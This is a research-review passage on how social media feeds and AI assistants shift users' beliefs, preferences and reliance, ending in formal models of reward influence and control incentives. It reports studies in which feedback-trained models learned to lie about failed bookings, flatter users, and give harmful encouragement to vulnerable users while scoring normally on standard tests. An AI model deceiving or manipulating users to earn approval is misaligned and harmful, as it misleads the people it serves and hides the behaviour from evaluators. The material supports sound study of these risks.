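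In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; results published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied how changing a social media feed affects users' feelings. They recruited 1,256 American users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024. After three days of normal use, a browser extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down, and in the other it added more of them.

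On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that come close to zero. The researchers found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X.

Participants gave these ratings the day after the experiment, so the change in warmth outlasted the exposure at least briefly. In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw less hostility also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness out of 100, but the survey afterwards showed no significant difference in these emotions. The later survey asked about the whole previous week and used a coarser scale, which may partly explain the result.

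A larger and longer experiment found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings favoured constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from a range of outlets.

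Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change relative to how much people differ. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for political opponents or support for political violence.

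Feelings therefore changed slightly, but knowledge of the news, the outcome closest to belief, did not. The researchers argue that the effects are sustainable because a platform could run such a ranking indefinitely. They gave the last survey while the altered feeds were still running, so their claim is about continued exposure.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes nearest to measuring preferences, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.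 It made them, for example, 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

A person's ranking of issues by importance can change because their beliefs change, even if their preferences don't. Someone who sees many posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and move it up the list while caring about safety exactly as much as before. Answers to the survey's questions about the war in Ukraine and the investigations into Donald Trump also depend on both factual beliefs and values. Switching to the algorithm had no detectable effect on party identification, hostility between parties or well-being. One possible explanation, from the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, is that deeper political identities take longer to shift than views on current issues.

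People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no significant change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's effects persist after people turn it off. They found that switching to the algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and that people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed, which plausibly explains the persistence. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

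This would be a lasting effect on the situation as much as on the person. A changed list of followed accounts keeps supplying the same material whether or not the user's tastes have changed. The inference also rests on comparing two groups, because the researchers did not turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from people who had kept the default.

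The same mechanism could explain why researchers working with Meta found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises another difficulty with such trials, which assume that each participant's outcome doesn't depend on how the researchers treat everyone else, even though users affect one another through what they post and share. A trial that changes the feeds of a small share of users could therefore miss much of what happens when a platform changes everyone's.

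*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, also provides evidence that the accounts people follow matter. The researchers used quizzes with rewards to get young adults to follow selected video creators. Following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy attitudes to the left and increased their political engagement. These outcomes again combine beliefs with preferences, and they show the effect of sustained exposure, not what remains after someone stops following.

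The clearest sign of the loop on a real platform comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised experiment on a temporary content moderation campaign. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender inferred their interests from this behaviour and rearranged their feeds to match. The changes in engagement continued after the campaign ended.

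This effect outlasted the campaign, but the researchers measured exposure and behaviour. The effect may have lasted because the recommender had changed its estimate of the users, while their tastes stayed the same. The researchers suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover "latent preferences", which would mean that the users already had these tastes before the campaign. To find out whether the users had changed too, a platform would have to show them and a control group the same list of items after the campaign and compare what the two groups picked.

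## How AI assistants change what people believe and want

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts other people have written, an AI assistant writes its own replies and can fit each one to its reader. Developers train it partly on what people think of those replies. In the usual method, people rate or compare replies, and a program called a preference model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Newer assistants also learn from written principles and from text that other models generate, but human approval is still central to their training.

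### Why approval can reward influence

People rate a reply after reading it, so the reply may already have affected the judgement they rate it with. If y is the reply, j(y) is the reader's judgement after reading it and A is their approval, a small change in the reply affects approval in two ways:

dA/dy = ∂A/∂y + (∂A/∂j)(∂j/∂y)

The first term is the gain from pleasing readers as they are. The second is the gain from changing their judgement, much as the merging car gained from changing the driver's response. Training on approval rewards the total, regardless of which term it comes from.

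Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. If the assistant honestly mentions that half of such restaurants fail, 60 per cent of users approve of the reply. Approval rises to 80 per cent when the assistant leaves this out, because users feel more confident. Training on user approval will therefore favour the misleading reply, although nobody asked for an assistant that misleads people.

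A one-step horizon removed the feed's incentive to change its user, but it gives less protection with an AI assistant, because the reply influences the user and receives its rating within the same step.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from this kind of reward. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, as the assistant. Language models, in most settings the same Llama model, played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the assistant model on the results and repeated the cycle. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

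Within a few rounds, the model was behaving harmfully in all four settings the researchers had built. It encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

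Encouragement and political agreement can win approval without changing the user, because they match what the user already wants or thinks. The booking lie works by creating a false belief, and the one-sided advice most plausibly does too. The model didn't need to change anyone's preferences to earn a higher reward.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the first setting vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It gave them harmful encouragement while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The model scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before the training.

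Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would reward such replies. They describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the result didn't depend on one model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study that Wen and colleagues published the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators into approving wrong answers.

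Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model of the kind used to train Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for the user, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often the assistant did these things. This is a milder test than repeated retraining, but it suggests that selecting for approval does not strongly encourage or discourage this behaviour.

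*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found that flattery was common in 11 models, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which other readers thought the writer had behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. Cheng and colleagues think that training on immediate user satisfaction has probably contributed to the flattery, though comparing finished models can't establish the cause.

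Some researchers want assistants to learn more from individual users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on average ratings serves an "average user" who may not exist. Gârbacea accepts that personalized training could manipulate users or lock in their present values, but considers these risks manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone. The 2 per cent result is a reason for caution. A model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, but may have a great deal about a regular user, including which replies that user tends to reward.

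### How a new belief changes a choice

Suppose the user deciding whether to invest their savings in the restaurant counts a success as a gain of 10 and a failure as a loss of 20. If they think the chance of success is 50 per cent, investing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so they keep their savings. If the assistant leads them to think the chance is 80 per cent, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so they invest. The assistant has reversed their choice by changing their estimate of the chance of success, but how much they care about gains and losses has not changed.

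The assistant could also produce this choice by changing a preference. If long conversations about living boldly led the user to count a failure as a loss of only 5, investing would be worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 even at a 50 per cent chance. Giving the user the correct odds would distinguish the two cases, because a user with a false belief would withdraw, while a user with a new attitude to loss would still invest.

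*Reliance* on the assistant, a readiness to consult it and follow its advice, can change separately. A user may start asking it about every financial decision without thinking differently about restaurants or about losing money. Reliance usually depends on trust, which is a belief about the assistant, or on habit.

### Persuasion on political questions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular side. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points towards that side compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per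 cent of the effect remained.

Agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs and preferences, as do the political attitudes in the feed experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure the two separately, but they varied how the models argued, which gives some indication of what changed.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less than that basic instruction did. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point.

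These results fit a change in belief better than a change in preference. They aren't conclusive, because a fact can also make someone care about a problem they had ignored, and a long list of claims may persuade just by making a case look strong. The claims also need not be true. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

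Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved opinions on UK policies by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

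The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Under these limits, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

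In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation with a model therefore had a small but lasting effect. Nobody in the study kept discussing the same issue with an assistant for months, as a regular user might.

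In the final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, so donors may have learned that a small gift goes further than they thought, without coming to care more about children. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

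Not every change in behaviour starts with a change of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI led participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, and supplying information changed attitudes but did not explain the actions. Some people may sign because an assistant makes a request hard to refuse, which would be closer to steering an action than to changing a belief or preference.

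Many people would welcome some lasting changes of belief. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which followed participants for two months. The outcome was belief in a conspiracy theory, so this is a clearer case of belief change than a shift in support for a policy. The change also needn't involve a new preference. A person who thinks the government staged an attack presumably wants to know who was responsible, both before and after seeing evidence against the theory.

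In 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation with an assistant makes people's beliefs more accurate therefore depends on what the assistant argues for and whether its evidence is sound.

### Flattery

An assistant can also distort a user's beliefs just by agreeing with whatever the user suggests. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and assumes the assistant is twice as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. After five, the odds are 32 to 1 and the user is 97 per cent sure. But if the assistant agrees with everything, its agreement carries no information, and the user should still be only 50 per cent sure.

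*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model of this problem in which users update their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability but can still become confident of something false. This happens much less often to simulated users who know that the assistant may be flattering them, but the risk remains. The result does not depend on any change in what the users want.

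*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a similar idea on people, who had to discover a hidden rule with an AI agent's help. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot affected people much like showing them only evidence that fitted their guess. They became more confident but got no closer to the rule. Because the experiment measured belief and the task had a correct answer, the researchers could identify the distortion directly.

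Personal conflicts rarely have such a clear answer. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering assistant or one that disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering assistant rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts.

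Whether someone is "in the right" depends partly on facts, such as what the other person knew or intended, and partly on values. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants may therefore have cared about fairness as much as before but judged an incomplete account of events. The experiments didn't distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about the facts, and they measured effects only straight after the conversation. They also lacked a neutral assistant, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving assistant making people more apologetic.

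Cheng and colleagues measured reliance separately. Participants trusted the flattering assistant more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Telling people that advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. People can evidently be wary of an assistant and still end up holding the belief it encouraged.

The experiment that comes closest to showing a change in preference lasted three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people in the US to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. The gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller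 on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group, a small effect of 0.19 standard deviations.

This is mainly a measure of reliance. Participants could have come to believe that the assistant was pleasant to talk to without changing what they wanted from advice. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation also changed a belief. It led participants to expect, possibly mistakenly, that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

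The flattering assistant's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They may have been judging the same kind of conversation by a higher standard, which would be a change in how they evaluate an outcome. Or flattery may have lowered their opinion of the people they were in conflict with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after one conversation, but they didn't test it over weeks. The study also didn't measure whether satisfaction recovered once people stopped using the assistant.

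After trying all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent of 500 participants most wanted to continue with the flattering assistant, often because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Most of them probably liked being understood before the experiment began, so their choice is evidence that assistants can satisfy this preference, but not that they created it.

### Looking for changed beliefs and values in real conversations

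Experiments assign people an assistant and a topic, so they can't show how often such changes happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They used other Claude models to rate the conversations, which kept the texts private, and checked a sample of the ratings against human ratings. They looked for false beliefs about reality, value judgements that were not the person's own, and actions at odds with the person's values.

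About 0.076 per cent of conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Most often, the assistant confirmed what users already suspected, for instance that a relative or an intelligence agency was persecuting them, and users then built on that confirmation. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

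The researchers found signs of actions that conflicted with a person's values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such regret suggests that the assistant had affected what the person did without changing their preferences, since they judged the result by standards they still held.

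The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. Many users did ask for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive or whether they themselves had acted wrongly, and tended to accept the answer. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could recognise a distorted value judgement only if the user expressed regret or something similar before the conversation ended, so they would have missed a gradual change over months.

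User ratings would be a poor way to find conversations that changed a person's values. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had acted and regretted it received fewer thumbs-ups than average, while those in which the user had adopted false beliefs received more. Users might likewise approve of conversations that changed their values.

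## Whether a formal model can tell the two kinds of influence apart

The experiments with feeds and assistants often showed that an answer or a choice had changed, but not whether a preference had. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues built a model that defines this difference exactly. The model is hard to apply because it requires knowing how the person would evaluate an outcome at each moment.

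### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). This has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function R(s, a, s′). The *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ. Its transition function covers both kinds of state, and it has a family of reward functions, one for each θ:

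T(s(t+1), θ(t+1) | s(t), θ(t), a(t))

R_θ(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

The AI system takes the action a, and the person's response is part of how the state changes. One action can change s, θ or both.

The two kinds of influence can be told apart by comparing the score the person gives each transition, with the same s, a and s′, before and after the system acts. If the score differs for any transition, the system has changed how the person evaluates things. Otherwise, it has changed at most the situation.

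In the earlier merge example, s contains the positions and speeds of the two cars, and θ contains the driver's weights. When the car moves over and the driver brakes, s changes. The driver gives −2 to a merge that makes them brake and −50 to a near-collision, both before and after the encounter, so θ is the same and the car has only steered the driver's action. The feed user who came to prefer politics to cookery gave a politics clip 1 at first and 3 six months later, so in that case θ has changed.

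An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one possible θ. Sadigh and colleagues' planner fits this description because it holds the driver's weights fixed, so the merge could not have failed the test.

People also change without any help from AI, so the model needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. If ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states a person goes through, a policy π *influences the reward* when

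P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

If 30 per cent of users would have drifted towards politics anyway, and the same 30 per cent drift at the same times with the feed running, the feed has not influenced the reward. If 45 per cent drift with the feed running, the feed has influenced it. This sense of "influence" is narrower than the everyday one, since a car could drive someone across three lanes without influencing the reward. The baseline is easier to picture for a car, which can stay in its lane, than for a feed, which has to show something.

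### Bob and the conspiracy posts

The paper's main example concerns Bob, the feed user who objects to conspiracy material until it converts him. At each step, the system either shows him such material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| | System shows conspiracy posts | System does nothing |
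|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The same transition scores −100 before the change and 100 after it, so by the test the system has changed Bob's θ.

Now suppose the system's reward is the score Bob gives at each step, based on his state at that step. Over one step, showing the posts earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10. The totals are 0 and 20 over two steps and 100 and 30 over three, so influencing Bob earns more reward from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one reward function to another but not back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

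The totals look different if one version of Bob does all the scoring. Over three steps they are:

| Scored by | Posts at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 300 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |

No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. The merge is not ambiguous in this way, because the driver would rather the car had waited and still thinks so afterwards.

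### Treating a taste as part of the state

A sceptic can object that θ is just another variable. The transition function already handles s and θ together, so a modeller could define one larger state, (s, θ), and one reward function over it. Braking would change one entry in that state and acquiring a taste for politics would change another, so the planner would need no special concept of preference change.

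This is mathematically correct. Carroll and colleagues themselves prove that once designers have decided how to score a whole history of states, cognitive states and actions, they can always rewrite the DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP. To do so, they store the history in the state and give zero reward until the last step, when they give the full score.

But the designers first have to decide how to score the step when a post turns Bob from one state to the other. The larger state records both of his outlooks, but it doesn't determine which one, or what mixture of the two, the reward function should use, so the sceptic has to choose. The obvious choice is the outlook Bob has at the time, but that gives the step-by-step total under which converting him scores higher.

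One defense of the step-by-step total is that Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his earlier objection. This assumes that the original Bob and the converted Bob score on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Adding their scores also invites a kind of strategic voting. If the original Bob knew how the system computed the total, he might raise his objection from −100 to −1,000, and influence would not become worthwhile until the thirteenth step. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

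The sceptic is right that the way θ changes doesn't distinguish it from a speed or a position. But θ has a different role, because it determines how the person evaluates things, including the state s. A change in θ therefore also changes the standard for judging that change.

Economists have had another reason to keep tastes fixed. In their 1977 paper, Stigler and Becker wrote that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes", and regarded appeals to changing tastes as ad hoc. They had a point, because an analyst who can always cite a new taste can explain any choice. If tastes are held fixed, the analyst has to find a change in something others can check, such as price or income.

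Carroll and colleagues cite two philosophers, Till Grüne-Yanoff and Sven Ove Hansson, who say this position could mean either that preferences really are stable or only that explanations that assume stable preferences are simpler and therefore better. The second claim is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to think a particular feed user's tastes have stayed the same.

A follower of Stigler and Becker might say that the politics fan has watched enough clips to recognise the people and follow the arguments, and so gets more of an enjoyment they always valued. The change is then in s, as a stock of knowledge, rather than in θ. The test detects no change of preference, because watching a clip with that knowledge is a different transition from watching it without. But the user picks politics under either description, and a system rewarded for clicks gains as much by building up the knowledge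 as by changing the taste.

Other economists explained apparent changes of preference by the timing of rewards. In 1955 Robert Strotz considered people who plan to save for retirement, fail to do so and regret it. He argued that their underlying preferences stay constant and that they fail because of how they discount future rewards. Discounting could explain why someone regrets an hour of scrolling, but not why they have come to like politics.

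### What behaviour can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data on what people do would not settle the matter. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which together give a policy π = p(R). A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the planner is whatever process, biases included, turns R into that policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one can always define a planner that produces π regardless of R.

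For example, a driver who always brakes for merging cars fits all of these descriptions:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid a crash | Sensibly |
| To crash | By picking the worst way to get what they want |
| Nothing | By braking, whatever the rewards |
| To brake, for its own sake | By taking the highest immediate reward |

Watching the driver for longer would not help, because the theorem applies even if the observer already knows what the driver would do in every state. A machine that acts on the driver's behalf also has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the driving makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

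Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The description of the driver who wants to crash and chooses badly is about as simple as that of the sensible driver, because the program only has to reverse both the reward function and the planner. The last two descriptions in the table are among the simplest of all.

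A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, unlike the theorem.

The theorem implies that behaviour alone can neither refute nor confirm the view that tastes are fixed. Suppose a person's policy changes from π₁ to π₂. For any reward function, one planner leads to π₁ and another leads to π₂, so the reward function could have stayed the same while the planner changed. Unchanged behaviour doesn't confirm fixed tastes either, because a driver who behaves exactly as before could have new preferences and a new planner whose effects cancel out.

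Observers therefore need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. An observer could assume that a person's planner has stayed the same, in which case a new policy implies a new reward function. This assumption would be wrong for Sadigh and colleagues' distracted drivers, because a lapse of attention changes the planner rather than the reward weights.

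The DR-MDP test also has this problem. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them in their current cognitive state. Researchers using a method that assumes people mostly choose well may conclude that a poor chess player is trying to lose. If the player took lessons and improved, the researchers could conclude that the player had started wanting to win. Recovering a "true" reward function would require either a complete model of human error or feedback from people who know everything relevant and reason without bias, and Carroll and colleagues expect to get neither.

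### Control incentives over a speed and a taste

The comparison so far has been about what happens to the person, but causal influence diagrams show what the system stands to gain. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), such a diagram has a node for the system's decision, one or more nodes for its utility (the reward it tries to maximise), and nodes for the other variables, with arrows from causes to effects.

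A system has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Both averages take into account what the system can observe when it decides. U is the system's utility when it follows its optimal policy. U_{X_d} is its utility when it still follows that policy but X takes the value it would have had under d.

In the merge, the car's best plan is to move over, which earns a reward of 0 because the driver brakes. If the car moved over but the driver went at the speed they would have gone had the car waited, the two would nearly collide and the reward would be −100. Because the two rewards differ, the car has a control incentive over the driver's speed.

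The same calculation works for the feed that shows ten politics clips to raise the user's interest in politics, which earns 45. If it showed the same clips but the user's tastes were those that ten cookery clips would have produced, each clip would earn 1, for a total of 10. The feed therefore has a control incentive over the user's tastes.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram permits a control incentive over X exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the utility:

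car's plan → driver's speed → car's reward

posts shown → user's taste → clicks → feed's reward

This criterion applies in the same way whether X is a speed or a taste. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply it to a state divided into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part, and the system can have a control incentive over both. They call a part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, which traders may be legally barred from deliberately influencing. Designers have to judge separately which parts are delicate, and the division between delicate and ordinary need not match the division between minds and physical things.

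A system can also benefit from a change in a variable it cannot affect. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has *value of control* but no control incentive. One example is the weights of the earlier driver, who would rather risk a near-collision than brake. The car would gain from a change in those weights, but a diagram of the 2016 planner has no arrow from the car's plan to them. If real cars affect drivers' preferences, the diagram is wrong and a control incentive may exist.

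The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so a path worth 100 points looks the same as one worth 0.01 points. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that it is often unclear which nodes to draw. A diagram of a feed, for example, could have one node for the user's taste or separate nodes for tastes, moods, beliefs and habits.

Steering a person's actions can also change their preferences. The 2024 paper describes a version of the cooking video game *Overcooked* in which a human and a robot share a kitchen. The human cares about the team's score but also has a preference between delivering onions and delivering plates, modeled as a number from 0 (all plates) to 1 (all onions). Delivering an onion moves the number halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a human with a preference of 1 can earn up to two more points per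 soup than a human with a preference of 0.

A robot that maximises the human's reward at each moment can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until the human gives up and fetches onions. A human who started at 0 is at 0.875 after three onions. The robot steers the human by getting in the way, much as the car steers the driver, and this changes what the human likes.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence includes side effects, which control incentives exclude. The feed with a one-step horizon influences the user's reward function when it strengthens their taste for cookery, but it has no control incentive over that later taste because it gains nothing from the change within its horizon. An audit for control incentives alone would miss this change.

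### What each system earns its reward from

The car and the feed differ in how their rewards depend on the person. The car's reward depends on where the cars are and whether they collide. When the driver brakes in the merge, the car already gets 0, the highest score in the example. If the driver came to enjoy making room, and scored braking at 2 instead of −2, the car would still get 0, so in a single encounter it gains nothing from the driver's approval.

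The feed's reward comes from the user's response. If the user's weight for politics rises from 3 to 6, every politics clip produces twice as much reward. The link is even more direct for Bob, because the system's reward is his evaluation.

The car and the feed do differ, but both are rewarded for people's actions, since a click is an action too. The difference is in how much each can gain from changing what people want. Almost all drivers already want to avoid a crash badly enough to brake, so the car has little to gain. A feed usually has more to gain, because users click more on what they like more. If a driver's existing preferences aren't enough to make them brake, the car's reward also depends on the weights.

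The difference also depends on the reward the engineers chose. Suppose they make the car courteous by subtracting the driver's loss from its reward. Merging still raises the car's reward by 5, but the driver's loss now lowers it by 2. If the car's behaviour could change the driver's weights, and its reward used the current weights, it could gain up to 2 by getting the driver to mind less. A taxi company that rewarded its cars for good passenger ratings would likewise give them an incentive to win approval.

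### Moods, hunger and beliefs

The result for the merge also depends on what the modeller puts into θ, which can include much more than preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants their assistant to serve it. If hunger is part of θ, the assistant has changed θ by feeding them. Carroll and colleagues consider it debatable whether this should count as a change in reward. A modeller can avoid the problem by recording in s that the person has eaten, which makes a first and a second breakfast different transitions.

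Moods are harder to classify in the car example. Suppose being cut off irritates the driver so much that, for the next five minutes, they score braking for another car at −60 instead of −2. By the test, a single merge has changed the driver's θ. We can still say the driver's preferences are the same if we use "preferences" only for rankings that outlast a mood. But the DR-MDP has no rule for how long a ranking must last, so the answer depends on how we define the word.

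Beliefs are easier to separate from preferences, at least in theory. Take the user whose assistant made them too hopeful about a friend's restaurant. If the transition ends when the user hands over the money, its score has changed. But if it continues until the restaurant succeeds or fails, the user scores each outcome as before and has changed only their estimate of the odds. To detect changes in preferences alone, the test must use transitions that run to the outcomes the person cares about.

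Kanwal and Tran make the separation explicit by giving the world, x, the person's preferences, θ, and the person's beliefs, b, their own variables:

P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here a is the action the algorithm chooses, and m is how its designers have it present information and options. Separating a from m helps show whether a change in the person comes from the algorithm's choices or from the product's design. But θ and b can't be observed, so the system has to infer both from behaviour, feedback and language. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them.

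Even if researchers could measure beliefs, designers would still have to decide how to use them. A system rewarded according to what the user believes about an outcome can gain by deceiving the user. Designers could instead base the reward on what the user would think of the outcome if their beliefs were correct, but they would again be deciding whose evaluation counts.

### The same numbers in a different story

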